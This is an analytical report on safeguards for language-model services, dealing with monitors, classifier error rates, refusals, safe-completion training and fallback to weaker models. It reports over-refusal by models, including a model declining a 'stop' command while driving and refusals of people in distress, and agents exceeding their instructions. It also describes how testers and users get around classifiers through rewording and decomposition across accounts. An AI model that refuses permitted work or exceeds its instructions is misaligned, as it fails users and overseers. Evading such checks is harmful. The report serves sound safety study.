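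Astra can also work as an agent that runs commands and changes files, sometimes for a long time. OpenAI added a misalignment monitor for this work, which checks the model's written reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by deleting data without being asked. A model that does this has left its permitted domain, whatever the user intended. The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause it, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. Some requests from other companies' software carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can send an alert about them but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

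A user can split a harmful task into permissible steps and spread them over several conversations or accounts. OpenAI therefore also gathers signals over time. Its tests on self-harm and violence used a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. In cybersecurity, repeated attempts to chain exploits can count against an account. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests and the monitors use more context. A business that serves many people through one account can attach an identifier to each person's traffic, so that one customer's behaviour does not count against the others.

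Accounts that reach a threshold may go to deeper automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer. This offline stage can use far more evidence than a check that has to finish before the user gets an answer. But it may begin after the service has given harmful help, and then it can only limit what the account does next.

### Published error rates

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the recall of the topical classifier and the reasoning monitor working together.

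| Area | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The test set was deliberately hard. It mixed borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity validated them. The system missed about one in twenty biology cases and one in five cybersecurity cases. Recall may well be higher on cruder misuse.

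The table doesn't report false positives, and recall means little without them because a monitor that flagged every message would score 100%. OpenAI also reported that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. The increase could reflect better detection, a wider safety margin, or both.

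SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents an outside benchmark that covers both errors by measuring whether a service refuses dangerous biology requests and still answers benign ones. OpenAI includes Astra's results in its system card, and they count the model's own refusals as well as outright blocks. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed to allow 4.7% of the benign requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

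The ratio of the two refusal rates measures how strongly a refusal indicates a dangerous request. Sol was about 66 times as likely to refuse a marked request as a benign one, and Astra about 18 times. Astra stops more dangerous requests, but each of its refusals is weaker evidence that the request was dangerous. Sol's ratio is approximate, since a small change in a rate near 1% would shift it a lot. SecureBio also found that scores change from one day to the next as developers modify their safeguards, so these comparisons quickly go out of date.

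The administrator's request belongs to a group with a much higher refusal rate. OpenAI tested Astra on defensive security tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of the exploit tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% with the wider permissions available to verified defenders, so the standard safeguards blocked nearly all the exploit work it could do. Most of these blocks were correct under OpenAI's policy, which restricts the activity for unverified users, but nearly all would be false positives if judged by a real defender's purpose.

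Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that the checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. It did not estimate how often this would happen. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, including false-positive rates on benign prompts. Without those rates, an assessor can compare how much misuse two services catch but not how many benign prompts they block.

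### Rain and users

A car's monitor uses signals physically connected to the danger, such as the degraded camera image that results when rain scatters light. The wording of a request is much more loosely connected to its purpose. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a test of AI agents on laboratory data, found significant refusal rates even on routine tasks. It attributes part of the problem to safeguards that respond to the surface language of a request instead of the underlying biology. Such safeguards may block a routine task because it contains suspicious keywords and miss a hazard hidden in a data file.

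A language-model service usually has an advantage over an automated car in warning time. A car in the middle lane cannot pause the traffic around it while its computer works out a response, and stopping creates a new danger. A chat service can hold back an answer for several seconds with little harm, and no one can use the answer until it is released, so the service has less need to predict an exit in advance. This advantage shrinks when the model acts as an agent, because a deleted file or an intrusion may be impossible to undo by the time a monitor running alongside has finished its check.

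The fields differ most in what engineers can learn after the event. Torfah and colleagues counted an alarm as false if the car would have stayed in its lane and hit nothing with the neural network still steering, which they could check in simulation. This is harder to check on a real road, because once a car stops, engineers can't observe what would have happened if it had driven on. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) treats the missing ground truth as a central difficulty even while the system is running, since the monitor must judge a component's performance without the right answers. Engineers can still inspect the recordings afterwards and replay the scene.

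Replaying a blocked conversation does not reveal why the administrator wanted the exploit. Specialists can label the text, and OpenAI had specialists validate its test cases, but their labels describe what a message contains. A recall of 94.8% means that the monitor flagged 94.8% of the cases labeled as ones it should flag, not that it identified 94.8% of people with harmful plans. Missed cases are also hard to count. An intruder who gets a useful answer has no reason to report it, so the provider learns mainly of misuse that its investigators happen to find.

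People also change their wording when a language model refuses a request, whereas the weather does not react to a car's rain sensor. In every round of testing GPT-5.6, the UK's AI Security Institute found ways around the cybersecurity safeguards, often within hours, although its testers had more information about the system than an outsider would. OpenAI worked to close the specific gaps, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Recall measured on a fixed set of known attacks is therefore likely to overstate the share of attacks a detector would catch from people who adapt.

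Honest users may also reword requests that fail. An administrator who tries three other wordings can look much like an intruder probing for a gap if the system counts repeated attempts.

### When nearly every alarm is false

This invented example shows why a classifier with good error rates can still produce mostly wrong alarms. A service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

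It catches 95 of the 100. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the other 9,999,900 requests, which is 99,999. Of the 100,094 total alarms, 95 are right, which is 0.095%, or about one in a thousand.

In general, if p is the share of requests that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged request is malicious is

r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

When p is very small, the false-positive rate matters far more than the recall. Raising the recall from 95% to 100% would add five true alarms to about 100,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only 95 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, or about one in 105,000.

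The same classifier's alarms would be right much more often if the problem were more common. In another hypothetical example, suppose a car meets heavy rain on one trip in a hundred. Over 10,000 trips, a monitor with the same error rates would raise 95 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about half of its alarms would be right.

When only one alarm in a thousand is right, a service can improve that rate by adding a second check that examines only the flagged requests. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 85 true alarms and 5,000 false ones remain, so 1.7% of the alarms are now right, nearly eighteen times the earlier rate. The check also clears about 95,000 harmless requests. But the service still flags nearly 60 harmless requests for every malicious one, and about 15 of the original 100 malicious requests now get through.

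A 1.7% chance of malice may justify withholding a dangerous detail, since that does an honest user little harm, but it is weak grounds for treating the user as an attacker.

### Checks that share their mistakes

The 5% in this example has to hold for the harmless requests that the first check flagged, which are the ones that look most dangerous, such as the administrator's. A second check that wrongly confirms only 5% of a random sample of security questions might confirm a much larger share of these, because the same words can trigger both checks. If it confirmed 40% of them, about 40,000 false alarms would remain, and only 0.2% of the alarms would be right. If it always repeated the first check's decision, it would remove no false alarms.

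The recall figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that this happens in practice, at least for missed cases. The estimates here assume that "overall" in OpenAI's results means that the system flagged either the prompt or the answer, and that all three figures cover the same cases. In biology, the prompt check missed 12.3% and the answer check 10.3%. If these misses were independent, both checks would miss about 1.3% of cases, but the system missed 5.2%, four times as many. In cybersecurity, the system would miss about 5.1% if the misses were independent, but it missed 19.4%, and checking the prompt added less than one percentage point to the recall from checking the answer. Because these two checks process different texts, two checks of the same text may well miss even more of the same cases.

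To counter this, OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training can prevent the two from learning the same mistakes from the same examples, much as independent simulations did for the voting decision trees. It does not help when the text leaves out the deciding fact, such as the administrator's authority to test the login page.

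Signals from earlier conversations add information, but they may be misleading for people in certain jobs. A penetration tester, for example, asks about exploits every working day. If the provider treats twenty flags in a month as twenty independent pieces of evidence, the tester will soon look almost certainly malicious, although all twenty flags have the same innocent explanation.

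## Refusing or answering in part

The simplest fallback when a check flags a request is to refuse. The model declines, perhaps gives a reason, and waits for the next message. This requires no second model or human reviewer. A refusal withholds the whole answer, so the reply contains nothing dangerous. In that respect it resembles a car stopping at the roadside, but the comparison is much weaker for what happens afterwards.

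### Refusal and the stopped car

A car in a minimal risk condition stays where it is until a person or system confirms that it may leave. A language model's refusal ends only one turn of a conversation, and the user can still pursue the task. If the service refuses to write an exploit, the administrator or an intruder can reword the request a minute later, try another company's model, or download an open-weight one.

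When a language model drives a car, refusing a command can mean failing to stop. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's speech into driving commands. They spoke 30 standard commands into a laptop. When told "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four, replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three chose the stop command. In a moving vehicle, the car would have kept going after this refusal. One refusal by an old model doesn't show how common the problem is, and Feakins and colleagues offer it only as proof that it can happen. They still count refusal among the hazards a safety case must cover.

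The software around a model can stop the system when the model doesn't. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four recent models drove a real Toyota Corolla around a cone course in a car park. Each driving command expires after 5 to 60 seconds, and the car then brakes, so if a model stops sending commands, the car comes to rest only after the last one expires. While the researchers were developing the test, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive at all, which was harmless because the car was parked.

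An AI agent that refuses to continue halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. Its designer has to decide what state the agent should leave the data in when it refuses, just as the designer of an automated car has to decide what state the car should be in after it stops.

### When the person needed an answer

A refusal can also do harm directly. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on social-media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. One AI judge recorded whether each model engaged with the person, and another checked the reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information. Most of the models rarely refused, but Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model, failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the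 collection they came from.

Models refuse some disclosures about suicide partly because of how they learn to refuse harmful requests. Goel and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide, and extracted the pattern that separated the two. The same pattern predicted which disclosures the model would refuse. When they suppressed it in two models, explicit refusals almost disappeared. The mechanism that blocks harmful requests therefore also contributes to turning away people in distress, although this does not prove that the models mistake their disclosures for harmful requests.

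Suppressing refusals raised the share of Phi-4-mini's replies with at least one fault from 44.7% to 71.4% on a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals. A protocol written with clinicians worked much better. It told the model how to acknowledge the disclosure, check the person's immediate safety and point to support. Across the full Reddit collection, between 17.8% and 63.9% of replies had a fault without guidance, depending on the model, compared with 1.9% to 3.3% with the protocol and labels describing each post. AI judges scored single replies, so the results are weak evidence about effects on real people. They do suggest that a designer who removes a refusal has to specify what replaces it.

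*PsychoSafe* (2026) proposes one such replacement for use when a model should still decline a request. The reply contains a clear but supportive refusal, a short step to calm the situation, a referral to outside help and a supportive closing. The referral may not be enough if the person rejects it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) followed 17 chatbots through 2,550 conversations and found large differences in how long they kept recommending outside help. Companies' flagship models were at both ends of the range.

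In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals and interviewed 16 of them. When one man remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. Another user moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after several refusals. Professionals pointed out that a therapist who has to break a client's trust can try to repair it later, but a chatbot may not be able to. The sample was small and self-selected, and the scenarios came mostly from complaints, so the study describes how refusals go wrong but doesn't measure how often they do.

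Users in the study wanted the model to ask what they meant before it refused. Asking would have helped the man who mentioned alcohol, since he had no reason to lie. It helps less in cybersecurity, because an intruder can give the same answer as the administrator.

### Training a model to answer in part

In August 2025 OpenAI published a training method that gives the model an option between full help and refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, begin with a weakness of the older refusal training, in which the model judged the prompt and then either complied or declined. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two versions of a question about the electrical set-up for igniting firework material from a distance. The model fully answered the first, which read like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which sounded slightly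 more suspicious. Both versions asked for the same dangerous figures, but the wording gave a different impression of the person asking.

GPT-5, the first model trained with the new method, withheld the figures even for the first version. Its answer, of a kind called a safe completion, gave the reason, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and included a circuit template without numbers.

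The training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the developers attach the relevant written safety policy to each prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it as it writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model discards the unsafe examples. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, so it has to learn the policy. Under the older instructions, the model could either comply or refuse. Under the new ones, it should answer harmless requests directly, give high-level guidance without operational detail for restricted requests, and refuse when even partial help would be unsafe, giving a reason and constructive alternatives.

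In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and receives a reward for each:

r = h × s

Here s is a safety score from 0 to 1. An answer that fully follows the policy gets 1, one with a severe or definite violation gets 0, and one with a minor or borderline violation gets a score in between. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

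Some invented scores for the fireworks question show the effect.

| Answer | Safety, s | Helpfulness, h | Reward, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| The same guidance with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The bare refusal gets a low reward, so the model learns to add something useful. The last row shows a possible weakness in multiplying the two scores, because a gain in helpfulness can offset a small loss of safety. Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly obeying the policy. Whether the trade-off happens in practice depends on how severely the grader marks borderline details.

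OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for a wrongful act. For example, a broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, but targeted, actionable help is not.

Safe completion moves the judgement from the user's intent to the content of the answer, because a grader can read the whole answer but can only guess the user's purpose. It also reduces the harm from a wrong guess. If an administrator asks for an exploit, a safe completion might explain the type of flaw and how to confirm that the repair is in place. An intruder who sent the same request would get that explanation too, but no working exploit. An honest administrator would also have to do without the exploit. In driving, this is more like continuing at lower speed within a restricted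 operational design domain (ODD) than like stopping.

### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair had the same architecture and training data apart from the safety method. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times. An AI grader sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

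In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness, which was rated only for safe answers, rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and safety education scores 2. The gain on malicious prompts came from replacing bare refusals with warnings, permitted information and safer alternatives.

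In the production pair, GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The controlled pair showed no general safety gain on malicious prompts, so GPT-5's improvement on those probably comes largely from its other differences from o3. The dual-use gain appears in both pairs, so it is better evidence for the method.

The remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A model that aims for a general answer may slip by revealing one detail too many, rather than giving the full answer it would give if it wrongly decided to comply.

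Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the grader. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated as safe 90% of the answers from the safe-completion model in the controlled pair and 87% of those from the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%.

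### The same task with three purposes

These tests compared different prompts in each category, so a model might have reacted to a prompt's topic or difficulty instead of its purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps the task fixed and changes only the stated purpose. A set of prompts might be about why staff pay fraudulent invoices. In the benign version, the writer is an accounts manager planning a training session. The dual-use version leaves the purpose open, and in the malicious version the writer wants to get a false invoice paid.

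The benchmark has 115 such sets. Each also contains four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt, which makes 805 prompts. AI models wrote and filtered the prompts, and four human annotators checked the result. Uppaal and colleagues then tested 20 models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.4.

They report average safety and the share of sets in which the model answered all three versions safely. The second measure shows whether failures are concentrated in a few sets or spread across many. For example, a model that gives three unsafe answers to the nine prompts in three sets has an average safety of 67% wherever those answers fall. It answered two of the sets entirely safely if the unsafe answers are all in one set, but none if there is one in each. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 answered all three versions safely in more sets.

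A third measure, utility, scores unsafe answers 0 and safe answers by their helpfulness, from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.56, and the average was 0.42. Malicious prompts lower these figures because they leave little room for useful help. On dual-use prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the average was 0.48. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these scores do not show the current limit.

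The failures on dual-use prompts are more informative than the scores. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers by the kind of help they gave, but outright refusals were too rare to analyse.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

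High-level answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. This is a problem for safe-completion training, which uses high-level guidance as its middle option. An answer without steps can still reveal the mechanism or weak point that the user was missing. In the invoice example, a general account of which checks companies tend to skip could be all a fraudster needs. Explaining how to verify an invoice would be safer, and the model could do so in detail.

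Models may choose abstract answers for the riskiest prompts, so the table does not prove that making an answer more abstract has no benefit. The grading is also less certain here than elsewhere. On dual-use prompts, the AI grader's harm scores differed from the human average by 0.78 on a 0-to-3 scale, while a single human differed from the other humans by 0.56. Even so, the gap between 58% and 19% is wide enough to make reframing the better default.

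Small changes in wording also affected whether answers were safe. Uppaal and colleagues compared each model's answers across five wordings of the same dual-use prompt. On average, all five answers were safe in 53.2% of cases, all five were unsafe in 21.4%, and the answers were mixed in the remaining 25.4%. A user who gets a safe answer can therefore sometimes get an unsafe one by rephrasing, even without meaning to. The two fireworks questions exposed the same weakness in o3, and it persists in models that answer in part.

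Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response was appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal. In those cases, the model could recognise the risk and identify the right fallback but had not used it, so better detection would not fix the failure.

### Whether intent can be left out

Safe-completion training reduces the role of intent without removing it. Under OpenAI's policy, the model refuses a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested is general enough to be allowed otherwise. *OpenSafeIntent* ties the expected response more closely to intent, with full help for a benign purpose, limited help for an unclear one, and a refusal or redirection for a harmful one.

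Both rely on what the user says. If a model gives more detail to the accounts manager, a fraudster can get the same detail by claiming to be one. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still help anyone who has learned the benign wording.

A user's admission of a harmful purpose is better evidence than a claim of innocence, because few people gain anything by falsely admitting to one. A service can reasonably give less help when a user states a harmful purpose, but it should be much more reluctant to give dangerous detail because a user states a harmless one, unless something outside the conversation supports the claim, such as a verified employer. Giving less help still offers limited protection, since the user can start a new conversation and leave the admission out.

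The user's purpose hardly matters for much content, so a rule about content can settle whether to answer. Anyone may know that software needs updates, and no unverified stranger should get instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Such a rule can't settle the administrator's request for an exploit, because the useful code is also the dangerous code. A partial answer can't give the administrator what the job requires without also giving it to an intruder. Unless the service judges who is asking, it must either refuse the administrator or help the intruder.

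### Astra's biology refusals

OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that show both sides of this trade-off in biology. OpenAI tested the model without the separate monitors, using prompts from synthetic data, adversarial testing and real traffic.

| Requests and measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe answers | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use: safe answers | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
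| Benign: not over-refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Astra gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of severe requests, compared with 5.7% for Sol, and to 3.0% of dual-use requests, compared with 8.9%. It also refused 2.2% of benign requests, up from 1.1%, so part of the change could come from greater caution. But Astra also does better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, which greater caution alone would not achieve, so the model has probably become better at telling these kinds of request apart.

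Biology is also an exception to Astra's general record. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones.

The dual-use score of 0.970 does not measure how helpful the safe answers were. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short post on the 2025 method, acknowledges that a model can be safe by refusing everything. Such a model would score 1.000 on the first two rows. To judge Astra's partial answers, an assessor would also need a helpfulness score for the dual-use requests, like the scores in the 2025 comparison.

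### Permitted pieces

The main objection to partial answers is that a user can collect them over several conversations, and the collection may violate the policy even if each reply complies with it. The reward in safe-completion training does not address this problem because it scores one response to one prompt, regardless of what the user obtained elsewhere. Automated driving has no similar problem, since slowing down safely on one trip does not make a crash more likely on a later one.

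A model that refuses harmful requests can still be misused through a series of questions that each look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that checks on single messages miss harm spread over many messages, and they argue that defences must consider a user's history. Partial answers may make the problem worse, because they give the user something useful where a refusal would give nothing.

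OpenAI's approach depends partly on how much help a dangerous project needs. In biology, it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it worries less about a single reply that slips past one layer of safeguards. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". On this view, a refusal delays the attacker, and its value depends on whether the provider notices the next attempt. Monitoring therefore has to span conversations, as OpenAI's account-level checks do.

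That works only when the provider can tell which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines this limit formally. A careful attacker may be harder to track than an honest user with one account, so the provider may have its longest record on the administrator, who has asked about the same login page under the same name all month.

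## Passing the request to a weaker model

A provider can also let another model answer. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's service can pass it to an older, less capable Claude model. That model may refuse or may not be capable enough to help fully. Still, the administrator may get some help with the exploit, and the company does not have to decide whether the person asking is an administrator or an intruder. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

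### From the flag to the next turn

Suppose the administrator's request reaches Fable 5 through a tool that a colleague built on Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software use the model. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes the steps for passing the request to a weaker model.

First, a safety classifier declines the request. The tool receives a normal response instead of an error message, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually a category. The categories are cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other harms. The administrator's request would probably fall under cybersecurity.

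By default the refusal is final. If the colleague has turned on fallbacks in the tool's settings, the API sends the same request to a second model within the same call. The developer can use the model Anthropic recommends for each category or list up to three from a permitted set, which the API tries in order. If they all decline, the tool receives the last model's refusal.

When another model answers, the response includes that model's name. A marker shows where the handoff took place, which two models were involved, and which category triggered it. For about an hour afterwards, the API sends later turns of that conversation directly to the model that answered, since Fable 5 would probably decline them too. Those turns carry no marker because no model declined them, so the tool has to check the model name to see which model answered. Anthropic does not guarantee this routing, and the API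 may send a turn to Fable 5 again at any time.

Switching is on by default in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and a label on the answer, and that the app then stays with the weaker model for the rest of the conversation. The user can go back to Fable 5 from a menu, but the original request may trigger another switch if it is still in the conversation. If the user turns switching off, a flagged request instead pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose a weaker model. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can cause a switch.

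Returning to normal service is much easier than restarting a stopped car because nobody has to confirm anything before Fable 5 gets the next request. Skipping confirmation is reasonable, since the classifier checks that request too.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, keeps the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the Fable version. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, requests can return the same "refusal" signal. The detailed guide to switching covers models up to Fable 5.1, so developers moving to 5.2 should check which model takes over in each category.

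### Partial answers and failed handoffs

A classifier can also decline a request after Fable 5 has begun to answer. If the tool shows text as the model writes it, the text already on the screen stays and the weaker model continues from it. If the tool waits for the whole answer, the API leaves out the partial text and the weaker model starts over. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text if there is no fallback.

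If the weaker model continues from Fable 5's partial text, the combined answer could be better than anything the weaker model would have written alone. The weaker model doesn't receive Fable 5's internal reasoning, but the visible text may already contain the hard part of the task. The earlier the classifier acts, the less this matters. A developer can rule it out by waiting for whole answers.

Some categories of request have no fallback model. When a request tries to make Fable 5 reproduce its internal reasoning, the guide recommends no other model, so the request remains refused. Competitors can train their own models on such reasoning, which is called distillation. At launch, Anthropic sent flagged distillation attempts to Claude Opus 4.8. It has not explained the change in the guide, but a likely reason is that the weaker models' reasoning is also worth copying.

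The refusal also stands when the fallback model is overloaded or the developer has used up its request allowance. The API then returns the name of a model for the tool to try later, without attempting the switch. Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough capacity for the switches they expect. This order of fallbacks is sound because a shortage of capacity leads to a refusal and never to an unrestricted answer from Fable 5. An overload of Fable 5 does not trigger a switch, so this mechanism handles domain exits but not failures.

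A developer can easily overlook these failures because a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that watches for errors will not count it. Anthropic recommends recording every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, then raising an alert when the two counts diverge. The safety argument for automated trucks requires a similar count.

### The biology boundary and its revision

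In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no switch. That figure covers all users, most of whom had no reason to ask about exploits or viruses. If one user in fifty worked in virology and had every session switched, and nobody else had any switched, the overall rate would be only 2%.

Biology users were switched to a weaker model most often, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced an update that cut biology switches by about 85% in the company's tests.

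The classifier follows written rules about which content to allow. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. If the test requests were the same before and after, about 85% of the earlier switches were for requests that Fable 5 is now allowed to answer. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish how often it misses such cases.

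Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty of these subjects with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone asking about those components could be developing a drug or planning to poison someone.

### What the weaker model cannot do

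Passing the request to a weaker model is the closest match to a minimal risk condition among the fallbacks in use. A stopped car is less dangerous than a moving one, whatever made it stop. Similarly, the safety of a model switch depends on the weaker model's lack of ability, which is the same whether the administrator or the intruder sent the request. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) summarised the reasoning at launch: Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests.

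Passing the request to a weaker model is a stronger safeguard than safe completion, because no wording can draw out an ability that a model does not have. In safe completion, the model can produce the dangerous detail and has to leave it out, and Uppaal and colleagues found that a different wording can sometimes bring it out.

Anyone can select Opus 4.8 and send it the same request, so a switch gives the user almost nothing new, apart from any text that Fable 5 had already written. If Anthropic was right to offer Opus 4.8 to the public, passing it a flagged request adds very little risk, even if the company is wrong about the user's intent.

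This holds only for requests that the classifier flags. An intruder whose wording gets past the classifier still receives Fable 5's full help. Switching to the weaker model therefore reduces the harm from a false positive but not from a missed case.

Cybersecurity tests of Fable 5 support the argument. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks because its classifiers detect them and trigger the switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran the tests charted in its launch announcement in a mode that blocks answers instead of switching, so Fable 5's lack of any progress on offensive tasks in that chart reflects refusals. With switching on, an intruder can make whatever progress Opus 4.8 allows.

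The weaker model may also be easier to attack. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on Fable 5.1, points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests was against the fallback model. This is partly reassuring, since the attackers broke only the less capable model. But an assessor also has to test the fallback model's own safeguards, because it receives all the flagged requests.

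### A different gap for each subject

The model that passes on a request and the weaker model that receives it both change over time. The June system card described a simple rule: flagged requests in Anthropic's apps went to the most recent Opus model. By the autumn, Anthropic was choosing the receiving model by the subject of the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows that requests to newer Opus models can now be switched to another model too.

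| Model that the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier model development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch |

Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic judged it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could create serious risk. Anthropic therefore gave it biology safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's. Opus 5.5 is more capable still, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers like Fable 5's. Under the original rule, releasing Opus 5.5 would have sent Fable 5's flagged biology requests to a model that Anthropic does not trust with them.

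The same model can also be the fallback in one subject and need a fallback in another. Opus 5 takes over biology requests from Fable 5 but hands its own offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that these handoffs happen less often than on Fable 5. The provider therefore cannot choose a fallback from a general ranking of models and has to measure the gap between them separately for each subject, and again with every release.

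Cybersecurity capability can be measured fairly directly, because a test can check whether an exploit works. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests. The actual fallback for these cybersecurity requests is Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5.

The evidence in biology is harder to interpret. In blind comparisons of molecular-biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. This is evidence of a gap in research ability, but it does not show whether the weaker models are too weak to help someone build a weapon.

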